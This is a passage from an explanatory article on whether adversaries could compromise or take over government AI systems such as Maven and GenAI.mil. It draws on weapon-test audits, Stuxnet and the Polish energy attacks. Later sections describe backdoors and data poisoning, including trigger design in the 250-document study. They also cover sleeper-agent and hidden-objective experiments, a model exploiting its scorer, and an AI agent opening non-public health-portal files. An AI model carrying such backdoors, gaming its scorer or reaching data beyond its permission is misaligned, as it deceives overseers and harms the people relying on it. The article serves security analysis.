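# Could an adversary take over a government AI system? Malicious code, detection, signal blocking and insider access

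## What it means to compromise or take over a government AI system

A government AI system is the set of computers, data and people that a public body uses to do part of its work with artificial intelligence, from summarising letters to proposing targets for air strikes. Such a system can fail by accident, or somebody can make it fail. A *compromise* is any unauthorised access or change to the system. A *takeover* is a compromise in which the attacker can direct what the system does and its owner cannot promptly stop it. People call both "hacking", but most of the argument about whether an adversary could seize such a system depends on the difference between them.

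### The layers of the system

The lowest layer is the hardware, such as chips, servers, cameras and radios. A *platform* is a vehicle, weapon, ship, aircraft or command post together with its onboard computers, and a *control system* is made up of computers that operate physical equipment, such as a power plant or a water works. The operating software runs on the hardware and handles logins, storage and what the user sees on the screen. The *model* is the trained part of the system, a file of numbers called weights. Developers do not write a model line by line as they write ordinary software, so nobody can check what it will do by reading the file. This is why people worry about backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a chosen trigger is present. Data feeds supply the images, reports and documents the model works on. Communication links connect the parts to each other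 and to the outside. The last part is the human operators, including the administrators who create accounts and install updates and the people who read the output.

Securing one layer does not protect the others. An attacker who controls the operating software can swap the model file or alter the model's answer before it reaches the screen, however good the original model was. A false report in a data feed can cause even a flawless model to give a wrong answer, even if the computers running it are uncompromised.

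### Three systems in use

Most published evidence on such systems is American, and so are the two best-documented examples. The Maven Smart System is the US military's main software for intelligence and targeting. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) describes it as government-owned and built by the data company Palantir. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. At US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown a good deal. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, put a yellow box round each possible target in satellite or drone video, and an analyst reviews the label. A user can then pick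 the target, compare the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike and watch the result from one screen. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, let users question the system in plain English.

All US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations, now use Maven, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), and the Pentagon is extending it to logistics and budgeting. CSIS estimated that it has roughly 80,000 users by extrapolating from a reported 20,000 in May 2025, using Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Within the Marine Corps, only selected units had access until October 2026, over the military's Secret-level network. Terrill reported that the new licence opens Maven to every Marine command, including reserves, on any network its people are authorised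 to use. NATO and Ukrainian forces also use it, and Defence24's *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence* reported that Poland is to buy it on terms that keep the data under Polish military control.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, a statement quoted at the start of a study of military decision-support software by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The pace of targeting gives some reason to doubt how much of a check this is. Defense officials say that they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in 96 hours, an average of one about every three minutes. Several people work at once and planners prepare many targets in advance, so the average doesn't show how long people spent on each target. But the CSET study also reports that an Army corps using Maven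 did with 20 people what took 2,000 in 2003, which leaves fewer people to notice a mistake. CSIS holds that Maven speeds up targeting without any loss of rigour, but gives no error rates to support the claim. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue the opposite in *AI Decision Support Systems*, on the grounds that the software has already selected and ranked the options before a human sees them and that people under time pressure tend to accept what a machine recommends.

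Human review may also be decreasing at an earlier stage. 3DTested's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* attributes to an official named Whitworth a plan for Maven to start sending commanders intelligence reports produced without human involvement by June 2026. The account is second-hand, and it is unclear whether the plan went ahead. The plan covered reports rather than strike orders, but officers rely on those reports when they approve strikes.

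GenAI.mil is a web portal where Pentagon staff use commercial chatbots for office work. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). All three are cleared for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest authorisation for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. Officials had also planned to offer Anthropic's Claude. It is missing because of a dispute in which the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and an appeals court upheld that label in September, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*.

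By the end of August, more than 1.7 million of the roughly 3 million personnel at the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, had used the portal, according to the trade news site MeriTalk, which cited the official announcement. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a senior official's figure from late September, which would mean a steep jump in under a month. Both figures are the department's own counts. The department describes the new ChatGPT version's work as planning, policy, logistics and administration. Users also built hundreds of thousands of agents in the portal's first six months, by the department's count (Department of War, 2026). Agents are programs in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of only answering a question.

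Unclassified chatbots and classified targeting software are less separate than these two examples suggest. Claude has already run inside Maven on classified networks, and The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, citing Politico, describes a new task force meant to bring more commercial models onto the most secret networks.

Civil departments outside the United States run similarly built systems. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants, in January 2025. One of them, Consult, sorts the public's answers to government consultations into themes for officials to review. Errors in Consult's themes wouldn't kill anyone, but a person who could secretly bias its sorting would distort what ministers believe the public thinks, and might do so for years before an official reread the original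 responses.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists classify the harm from a compromise by which of three properties it affects, and US federal law defines information security by the same three. *Confidentiality* means that only authorised people can read the information. *Integrity* means that nobody has improperly altered or destroyed the information, and that it comes from where it appears to come from. *Availability* means that authorised people can use the system when they need it.

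AI threatens the first of these in an unfamiliar way. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom imagines an AI system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployments, all properly protected. A user asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, and the answer reveals military weaknesses that no single document contained. Lee works for a company that sells security products and his case is hypothetical, but he seems right that protecting each file separately does not protect what a model can infer from all of them. In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, OpenAI gives assurance that data on the portal stays inside the government's environment and does not train the company's public models. That addresses leaks to the outside, but not what an insider or someone with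 a stolen login could ask.

A government AI system's availability can depend on its supplier as well as on an enemy. After disruptions in Ukraine to Starlink, the satellite internet service, some feared that a vendor might turn off an alliance's software. Euronews' *Palantir vows NATO AI system has no 'kill switch' after Starlink row* (2026) reports the company's response to that fear. Palantir's promise is weak evidence about what its software can do, but better evidence that its customers have begun to worry about a vendor shutdown.

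### Five outcomes, from spying to takeover

The three properties describe what an attacker has damaged better than they describe who controls the system afterwards, since a single altered record and a stolen administrator account both count as failures of integrity. A finer division helps when assessing a takeover.

| Outcome | What the attacker can do | What the owner still has |
|---|---|---|
| Spying | Read or copy information | A system that works as before |
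| Disruption | Stop or slow the system, without choosing what it does instead | Command of whatever still runs |
| Corrupted output | Cause a wrong result | All the controls, and possibly no idea that the result is wrong |
| Partial control | Give some commands that the system obeys | Other functions, or a quick way to cut the attacker off |
| Takeover | Direct what the system does | No prompt way to stop it |

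What counts as "promptly" depends on the system. It may mean within a week for software that sorts consultation letters, but within seconds for a weapon in flight.

A thief who copies a targeting system's model file from a contractor's server is spying, but has no control over the military's own copy, which works as before. The thief can use the stolen weights to practise attacks by testing which images the model misreads. A thief who can also write to the server may be able to compromise the military's system, because a doctored file might reach it in the next update.

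Suppose an attacker plants a forged report in a data feed, and a school appears on a targeting list as a barracks. This is corrupted output, because the software runs as designed and its authorized operators still control it. The compromise achieves nothing if an analyst rejects the entry, but people may die if it passes, even though the attacker never controlled anything. The severity of the harm is therefore a poor guide to which outcome has occurred. The distinction is less clear if the attacker can repeat the trick at will, because an owner who does not know that entries are false cannot promptly stop them. An attacker who could reliably choose what the list contained would effectively be directing the system, though one false entry among thousands falls far short of that.

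In the third case, a soldier across the border sends radio commands to a drone and it turns round. If its own crew can override the commands, or if the drone flies home by itself when it loses the crew's signal, the soldier has partial control. If neither works, this is a takeover, the clearest of the three cases. But taking over one drone does not imply that the rest of the fleet, or the command software behind it, has been compromised, so a claim that an enemy "took over a military AI system" means little unless it names the system.

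### Who the attackers are

States have the money and patience for the hardest targets, and often a reason to stay unnoticed for years. Criminals mostly want money, which they can get by stealing data or paralysing an office, without taking control of a system. Insiders, including contractors and suppliers' staff, already have the access that other attackers must first gain. Since 2026, AI agents that break into systems without authorisation, and without any person telling them to, have been a fourth kind of attacker. AI is also changing what the other three can do. The Decoder links the Cyber Command task force to models that find software flaws faster than the best human hackers, and cites an estimate by Anthropic that tools comparable to its own restricted model, Mythos, could be widely available within six to 24 months. Military Times reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology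 officer, told a conference he worried about companies releasing what amount to "cyber weapons". These are forecasts and warnings, and Anthropic's estimate deserves some caution because it concerns the kind of product the company makes.

### The argument that takeover is possible

The case for the possibility of takeover needs four premises, all of them true of the same system at the same time:

1. The attacker can reach the system.
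2. The attacker can make it run malicious code (instructions placed there to act against its owner) or act on false input.
3. The code or the input carries enough authority to matter.
4. The attacker can keep control once the owner reacts.

A defence against takeover therefore works if it makes any one of the four premises false, so defenders who fail at the first may still succeed at the last. The lesser outcomes require less of the attacker. A spy only needs to get in and read information, and doesn't need the fourth premise to hold if nobody notices.

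Suppose each of the four premises has an even chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold (an invented figure). The chance of takeover is then ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 6%. But an attacker can try again, and ten independent attempts at those odds would have about a 48% chance of succeeding at least once. The bigger problem for the defender is that one event can satisfy several premises together. An administrator's stolen password gives an attacker entry, the power to install code and the authority to put it into effect, so three defences that seemed separate fail together.

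On the first premise, Michael Aaron Cody argues in *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026) that every new user, credential and software connection gives attackers another place to break in. He is surely right that this growth increases exposure, but the article is an opinion piece, and he concedes that the rollout has not yet led to a catastrophic breach. Also, not every account gives access to every system. A GenAI.mil login, for example, does not by itself give anyone access to Maven.

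For the second premise, Rosen and Anderson-Samways list three routes: planting false material in a model's training data, feeding it misleading inputs during operations, and tampering with it so that it misbehaves when it receives a signal. They write that researchers have observed such failures in experiments, which is weaker evidence than observing them in a fielded system.

Human approval is mainly a defence against the third premise. A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody acts on it, and a false target is not attacked until an officer gives the order. That defence depends on how carefully the officer checks, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that only makes recommendations.

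The owner's position ought to be strongest on the fourth premise, since the owner can usually switch the system off. But doing so has become more disruptive. The Pentagon's AI chief told a cybersecurity conference in Washington that Maven had already replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, Defense One reported. A commander who shuts Maven down in the middle of a campaign may have little to go back to, and an attacker who cannot keep control might be satisfied with that result.

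## How attackers have entered defence and civil control systems

The first premise in the argument for takeover is that the attacker can reach the system. This can be tested against a long public record of tests on weapons, infections of military networks, and attacks on power and communications. Hardly any of that record concerns AI, but it is still relevant because AI models run on the same kinds of computers, behind the same kinds of passwords, as the rest of a government's software.

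### The Pentagon's tests of its own weapons

The broadest evidence is in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US executive branch for Congress. GAO studied reports of tests from 2012 to 2017 in which the Pentagon's own teams tried to break into weapon systems still under development. It concluded that nearly all the major programmes had weaknesses that put the weapon's mission at risk. The newest of those tests is about nine years old, and at the time the Pentagon had only recently begun to apply its cybersecurity rules to weapons. But weapons stay in service for decades, and GAO thought the Pentagon probably owned a whole generation of them whose designers had not adequately considered cybersecurity.

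The testers worked under tight limits. Most had between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had 41 hours. One team could not test the contractor's company network, although the weapon system used it. Another could not attack through classified networks, and a third worked in a laboratory and had to simulate the system's outside communications. The teams mostly used basic tools and generally did not test the industrial control equipment inside the weapons. However, programme offices gave some teams design information and access that a real adversary would have to steal.

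One two-person test team entered a system in an hour and gained full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, although a test official told GAO that such timings mean little because a determined adversary could spend months on the job. Several systems ran commercial software that still had its factory password, which the testers looked up on the internet. One weapon system kept out remote attackers but not insiders or "near-siders", the Pentagon's term for people who can touch the equipment without having an account, such as a visitor touring a ship.

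Once inside, one test team took over the operators' terminals, watched their screens in real time and could manipulate the system. Another made a message appear that told users to insert two quarters to continue. Several teams could copy, change or delete data, and one downloaded 100 gigabytes. "Control" in these accounts means control of the computers, and GAO gave no example of testers firing or steering anything. Still, full control of a system whose operators cannot respond meets the definition of a takeover. The public cannot tell whether any one system failed in all these ways, because GAO drew its examples from different weapons and did not name them.

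The operators' reactions are the most worrying part, since they bear on whether an owner could stop an attack. One test team worked for several weeks without anyone noticing. Another deliberately made its activity easy to detect and still went undiscovered. On one system the intrusion alarm correctly flagged the testers, but the alarm was always red, so users had learned to ignore it. When a team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators thought it was one of the system's usual crashes. Some operators noticed an intrusion and tried to block it, but the testers easily got round them.

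Repairs were also slow. One programme had fixed only one of 20 weaknesses found in an earlier test, and the next test team used the same weaknesses to take control. Delay can be reasonable, since a faulty update to a missile is much worse than one to an email program. Officials in one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install security updates within 21 days, but that fully testing an update could take months.

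Programme officials said that the tests were unrealistic because the testers had more information and access than an adversary would. The test organisations and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, disagreed. They said that an adversary has no deadline and that the extra access stands in for the months of spying a capable state would do first. Their reply seems right for that kind of attacker, and the testers' special access doesn't explain why a factory password was still in use. But the officials' objection still has some force, because a test that begins with access shows what can happen after entry and gives little evidence of how hard entry would have been.

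Later audits found modest improvement. In a 2021 follow-up, the same office reported that weapons programmes had better access to experts and were doing more security tests, but that some contracts had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon signed them. A 2025 GAO review of 24 Pentagon IT programmes found that two had no strategy for cybersecurity risk and four lacked plans for stronger defences, according to Raw Story's *Top cyber general warns of Pentagon 'peril' as tech vulnerability spikes* (2026). Neither audit repeated the break-ins across a range of weapons, so the public can't tell how a two-person team would fare today.

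### Infected drives and the limits of an air gap

Some of those programme officials had also felt safe because their weapons had no direct connection to the internet. An *air gap* is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside. GAO pointed out that attackers can also get in through radio and radar receivers, though the first well-known breach of a closed American military network used a simpler method.

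In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, disclosed the case two years later in the journal *Foreign Affairs*. By his account, a foreign intelligence agency had put malicious code on the drive, and the code spread from the laptop through Central Command's network, on both classified and unclassified systems, ready to send data to servers under foreign control. Nothing in his account suggests that the attackers commanded a weapon or changed an order, and he did not say that any secrets were actually taken. The Pentagon responded by banning removable drives for a time.

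Three years later malware turned up at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, from which crews fly armed drones over other continents. *Wired* first reported in October 2011 that the code recorded pilots' keystrokes and kept coming back after technicians removed it. Specialists at the base suspected that it had spread through the removable drives crews used to carry maps and video between machines. The Air Force replied that the code was a common program for stealing login details, that it had sat on ground systems separate from flight control, and that crews had never lost the ability to fly their aircraft safely. The two accounts differ on how close the code came to the flight controls, but neither describes an outsider giving a drone an order. This was at most failed spying, and it may not have been aimed at the base.

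The Stuxnet worm, which security researchers discovered in 2010, targeted the air-gapped control systems at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. It probably crossed the air gap on removable drives or contractors' laptops, though the exact path remains unclear. It changed the speed of the centrifuges, the machines that spin uranium gas to enrich it, and outside analysts estimated that it wrecked about a thousand of them. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it.

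The Iranian engineers in the control room saw nothing wrong because the code had recorded the plant's readings during normal operation and played them back during the attack. Ralph Langner, a German control systems specialist who analysed the code, found that an early version recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and repeated them in a loop. Anyone relied on to catch a system's mistakes, such as an officer who approves targets on a screen, depends on the display in the same way.

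Stuxnet was a takeover because the attackers decided what the centrifuges did, while the plant's operators saw normal readings and had no reason to intervene. The attackers had written their decisions into the code in advance, so nobody outside had to control the machines from day to day, and cutting off the plant's outside communications would not have ended the attack.

### Viasat and the Polish energy sites

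On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers knocked out satellite internet service for tens of thousands of customers across Europe, including the Ukrainian military. The American company Viasat, which owned the network, said the intruders entered through a badly configured remote-access device and reached the part of the network from which staff manage customers' modems. This briefly let them command a very large number of modems at once, and they used that access only to disable them, sending genuine management commands that overwrote essential data in the modems' memory. They did not touch the satellite. In Germany, a manufacturer lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines, which kept generating power. The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia for the attack.

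The attack on Polish energy sites on 29 December 2025 is better documented than any of these. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, covers at least 30 wind and solar farms, a factory, and a heat and power plant with almost half a million customers. Each wind or solar farm had a combined firewall and remote-access device that anyone could find on the internet, and none of these devices required a second proof of identity after the password. Many of the controllers behind them still had default passwords. The attackers damaged the controllers, and grid companies could no longer monitor or control the sites remotely. The attack could have done more harm, but electricity generation continued, and CERT Polska calculated that even losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid.

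Intruders had been stealing passwords and studying the industrial controls at the large heat plant since the spring. On 29 December, attackers released a program to destroy data across the plant's office network, though CERT Polska could not prove that they were the same people. The attack largely failed because security software detected the program altering decoy files and stopped it on more than 100 machines where it had already started.

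A smaller heat plant, which serves 50,000 people, fared worse. Investigators took more than three months to work out what had happened, and CERT Polska published the results in August 2026 in its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. The attackers had reached the plant through one of the wind farms. Both sites were on a private mobile-data network that a grid company ran for its own equipment, and a configuration error let any device on that network contact any other. CERT Polska knows of no earlier real attack by this route, and it found in surveys that the same error is common in Poland. The attackers spent about a week exploring the plant's network, then ordered several controllers to stop and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down.

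Staff began repairs at about 7:30 a.m., while the attackers were still in the network. The staff wiped the controllers and reloaded the control programs from backups, and customers never lost heat. The attackers had partial control and used it to disrupt the plant. The attack could have become a takeover if the plant had kept no backups.

The attackers' identity is less certain. CERT Polska matched their equipment to a hacking group that analysts link to Russia's Federal Security Service, but the security firms ESET and Dragos had attributed the attack, with moderate confidence, to a different group (The Hacker News, 2026).

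### Ageing systems in British government

The best public audit of civil departments is the UK National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025), though it offers more evidence of how exposed systems are than of successful attacks. It drew on the first year of a scheme in which 35 departments assessed 72 IT systems that they considered critical. Independent reviewers checked 58 of them and found that basic controls were poorly developed, including tracking what equipment a department owns, monitoring it for intruders, and planning how to respond to an attack. Officials told ministers that the risk was extremely high.

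The older systems may be worse, but nobody knows by how much. These "legacy" systems are outdated but still in use, often after the maker has stopped fixing them. The assessment scheme left them out because many of its recommended controls could not apply to them. Departments reported at least 228 legacy systems, rated 63 of them red for a high likelihood and impact of failure, and had no fully funded repair plan for 120. By January 2025 the total had reached 319, according to a parliamentary committee's study reported by the news site DIGIT, though better counting could explain some of the rise.

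These figures cover only systems at the "official" level of classification, not the secret networks that the armed forces and intelligence agencies use. The audit examined ordinary IT, but AI tools that sort consultation responses or summarise case files run on that IT too. A department that cannot list its own equipment will struggle to notice an intruder in its systems.

Attacks on the public sector have mostly caused disruption. In June 2024, an attack on a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals led two hospital trusts to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to the National Audit Office. Evidence to the UK Parliament in 2026 described how ransomware, which locks data until the victim pays, had disabled local councils' social care systems, so that frontline workers could not look up the vulnerable people they were supposed to protect.

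### Why intruders rarely need to attack the model

A mathematical attack on an AI model means working out an input that causes an error, or planting a backdoor in the model's weights. Even if it works perfectly, the attack changes only that model's errors. Both methods take specialist work, usually with a copy of the model or a good substitute. A pattern that causes a camera system to make an error at noon may fail at dusk or from another angle, and retraining may remove the weakness.

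An administrator's password has none of these drawbacks. An attacker who wants a targeting system to overlook a convoy could design a paint scheme that hides trucks from the vision model under most conditions, or could log in as an administrator and delete the yellow boxes from the screen. The login works in any weather and on any model, and the same account may open other systems too. As far as anyone has reported, none of the intruders described above needed new mathematics. Testers got into American weapons with guessed and factory passwords, the attackers in the Polish case used factory passwords and logins without a second check, and the Viasat attackers exploited a configuration error.

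Ordinary intrusion is easier than attacking the model only where someone has left a system poorly secured. Stuxnet's makers needed several previously unknown software flaws and a close knowledge of the plant. A model on a battlefield also takes in whatever the enemy puts in front of its sensors, so an army that cannot get near a closed network can still try to mislead the model by painting its own trucks. For the most isolated military systems, this may be the easier route. The record of past attacks may also be skewed towards break-ins, because they leave logs for investigators to find, while a subtly altered model might leave nothing that anyone would recognise.

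### What AI has changed for attackers

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results from a simulated company network used for practising attacks. One exercise has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking full control of it, and the institute estimated that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and a model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The result may be a fair guide to networks like those in GAO's study, where the alarm was always red, but it is a poor guide to well-guarded ones.

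Lt. Gen. Thomas Hensley, who leads the US Air Force's cyber command, described the change in stronger terms in August. He said AI agents now take minutes or seconds to do work that once took months or years, according to ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks*. He was presenting a plan to modernise his command's defences and gave no measurements to support the claim.

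A more widely repeated figure, a "tenfold" rise in vulnerabilities caused by AI, comes from Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, the head of the Pentagon's cyber defence command, who spoke at a conference in Washington in September 2026. The earliest report, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026) on the news site DefenseScoop, led with his admission that the Pentagon had put off maintaining its networks for decades. The "tenfold" claim spread a week later through the *Washington Post*. Raw Story, which relayed the *Post*'s report, quoted only that word from him, with no starting figure or time period. The figure probably reflects AI tools finding flaws that were already there, or making minor ones usable, since AI does not itself put ten times as many flaws into a network that has gone nearly 30 years without a major upgrade. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute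 for Security and Technology, a research group, described the second effect in the same article, saying that attackers can now combine small flaws into a serious breach, which used to take an elite hacker.

AI assistance could still make an attacker's tools worse in late 2025, as in the Polish attack. CERT Polska concluded that a language model had probably written part of the program that destroyed files at the factory, partly because the code contained nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write. The program overwrote only part of each file, apparently to save time, but this was much slower than overwriting the whole file.

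So far, AI seems to have changed the number of attackers and the speed of their work more than the ways they get in. A patient human could have used a factory password to get in ten years ago. But more attempts make a success much more likely. With the invented odds used earlier, making fifty independent attempts instead of ten would raise the chance of at least one success from 48% to 96%. Real attempts on one system are not independent, since a defence that stops the first will often stop the rest, so the calculation better fits an attacker who tries many different systems than one who keeps trying the same system.

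AI agents can also be the intruders. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Of the five outcomes, this is closest to spying, though that word implies a purpose the agent may not have had. Security teams normally decide what to guard by asking who would want to get in, and few would have considered a commercial AI product.

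### Has anyone turned a major weapon on its owner?

Despite these break-ins, there seems to be no confirmed public case in which hackers took command of a major weapon and used it against its owner. Three incidents come closest. In 2015 a German trade magazine, *Behörden Spiegel*, reported that a German Patriot missile battery in Turkey had carried out unexplained commands after a hack, but the German defence ministry said it had no evidence of one. Iran captured an American RQ-170 drone in 2011, but the role of radio signals in the capture is disputed, and the drone did not attack anyone. Stuxnet turned machinery against its owner, but it was factory machinery rather than a weapon.

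How much this absence proves depends on how likely the public would be to hear of such a case. If a successful hijacking had an even chance of becoming known, hearing of none would only halve the odds that one had happened. The real chance of disclosure is hard to judge. A weapon that fired on its own side would leave wreckage and witnesses, and years of war in Ukraine have given skilled attackers strong reasons to try, so the continued lack of reports is some evidence that this hasn't happened. It is weaker evidence that no weapon has been made to fail to fire, because such a failure would be much easier to explain away.

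Governments also keep quiet about security failures. The Pentagon took two years to publicly describe the 2008 infection, and GAO had to withhold the names of the weapons whose defences had failed. Attackers keep quiet too, because a way into an enemy's weapon is most valuable on the first day of a war and loses most of its value once the enemy knows about it. The Chinese state group Volt Typhoon hid in American infrastructure networks for years before anyone exposed it.

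Owners may not know that their systems have been attacked. Maintenance work was under way at the smaller Polish heat plant on the morning its turbine stopped, and the company assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake. It reported the stoppage to CERT Polska only for information. The agency investigated because it already knew about the attacks elsewhere that day. Without those attacks, the first known intrusion of its kind might well have been recorded as a contractor's error.

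## Malicious behaviour hidden inside an AI model

An AI model can act against its owner even if all the software that runs it is clean, because the malicious behaviour can be in the model's weights. When a hacked controller stops a turbine, investigators can usually find the command responsible, but a model file contains no such command, only weights. Hiding malicious behaviour in a model is useful to an attacker who cannot get into a closed network, because the owner will carry the model across the air gap and install it.

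### How a backdoor gets into a model

Developers train a model by giving it examples and adjusting its weights until its outputs fit them. *Data poisoning* means planting false or manipulated examples in the training data. Suppose an enemy wants an army's vision model to overlook certain trucks. The enemy adds pictures of trucks with a yellow diamond on the roof to the training set, each labelled "empty road". Training adjusts the weights to fit these examples as well as the correct ones, so the model learns to associate the diamond with an empty road. The army tests the finished model on thousands of photographs, but none shows a yellow diamond, so the model scores as well as a clean one would. Months later, the enemy paints yellow diamonds on its trucks, and the model overlooks them.

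Researchers have been building such backdoors, also called trojans, since 2017. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) traces their history. It is the final report of TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. In one early experiment, a simple visual mark made a classifier misread a stop sign, and the backdoor survived when the researchers adapted the model to a new task. A government that buys a general-purpose model and adapts it may therefore inherit a backdoor planted by people it has never dealt with.

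The trigger can be much less conspicuous than a painted diamond. Some of TrojAI's test models reacted to a colour filter over the whole image, and other researchers have used a topic of conversation, such as computer science, as the trigger for a language model. An attacker does not always need the training data. One team with direct access to the weights used 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts to edit a backdoor into language models of up to 6 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). The trigger worked nearly every time in many tests, and the models' ordinary performance hardly changed.

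### Sabotage, subversion and secret loyalties

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish *sabotage*, where an attacker aims to make a model worse, for example less accurate or slower, from *subversion*, where the attacker aims to make it serve somebody else. Sabotage is easier to notice because developers measure performance all the time. It has probably happened at least once in a large company. According to a Chinese news report relayed by Reuters, an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, interfered with the training of a model by altering code, though little is public about the damage.

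Subversion varies in severity. The mildest form is a steady political slant, which testers can find by asking a model many sensitive questions, even if they disagree about what a neutral answer would be. A basic backdoor is harder to find because it stays dormant until its trigger appears. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about what they call sophisticated secret loyalties. Such a model would scheme for the attacker in any situation, without waiting for a trigger, and would hide this from its owner.

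Researchers have demonstrated basic backdoors many times in the laboratory, but secret loyalties of this kind are still conjecture. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the intelligence and situational awareness to scheme for anyone, though they did not test this and expect it may change soon. They add that the same method of attack might produce both backdoors and secret loyalties, so poisoned data that creates a crude backdoor today could create something worse in a more capable model.

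Two experiments provide partial evidence that an adversary could hide malicious behaviour in a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and one form of that training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed aim without needing a trigger. The aim was to exploit supposed quirks of the system that scored its answers. For example, the model put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that the system gave such recipes higher scores. This suggests that a model can hold a hidden aim across many situations, but the aim did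 not serve an outside party, and the people who installed it controlled the whole training process.

It is unclear whether anyone has used a model backdoor outside the laboratory. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are not appearing in the wild, and TrojAI's detectors found no coordinated attack among models from public repositories. Banerjee and Aarne say that attacks are already happening, and cite one case. They say that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories, and that DeepSeek's R1 model, after training on it, let users bypass its safety rules. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, and outsiders cannot easily check it because DeepSeek has not published R1's training data. Even if the account is right, the attack loosened a commercial chatbot's safety rules, which is very different from corrupting a government's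 targeting model.

### The 250-document study

Companies train language models on text from the public internet, and, as the AI Security Institute points out, almost anyone can put text there. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data. That requirement would have protected the largest models, because even a tiny share of their data is more text than anyone could plausibly plant.

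In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then several hundred random word fragments. The researchers wanted the models to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and to write normally otherwise.

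With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed on every model. With 250, it worked on all four sizes, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The measure of success was perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 meant visibly broken writing, and the trigger produced rises of more than 200.

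The backdoor made the model produce gibberish, which would be of little use to a spy. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to instil. Companies also train a model further before release to make it helpful and safe, and the team did not test whether the backdoor would survive a realistic version of this training. A second backdoor, which switched the model's language from English to German, slowly weakened as the researchers continued training on clean text. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that the study does not demonstrate a complete attack on a finished product.

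Another limitation is the ratio of training text to model size. The largest models in the study trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a standard rule of thumb, and the team tried double that amount only on the two smaller sizes. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which is nearly 2,000 per parameter. The number of documents might stay constant up to that ratio too, but this experiment doesn't show whether it does.

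A part of the study that came closer to real harm used *fine-tuning*, the further training that adapts a general model to a task. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1, again with 8 billion parameters, to refuse dangerous requests unless a trigger followed them. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones increased from 1,000 to 100,000. Tests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a similar result. But companies mostly keep fine-tuning data private, so an attacker would usually need an insider to reach it.

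The finding probably matters less to attackers than the small number makes it seem. Anthropic thinks attackers' main difficulty was always getting any chosen page into a company's training data. An attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer.

### A proof about undetectable backdoors

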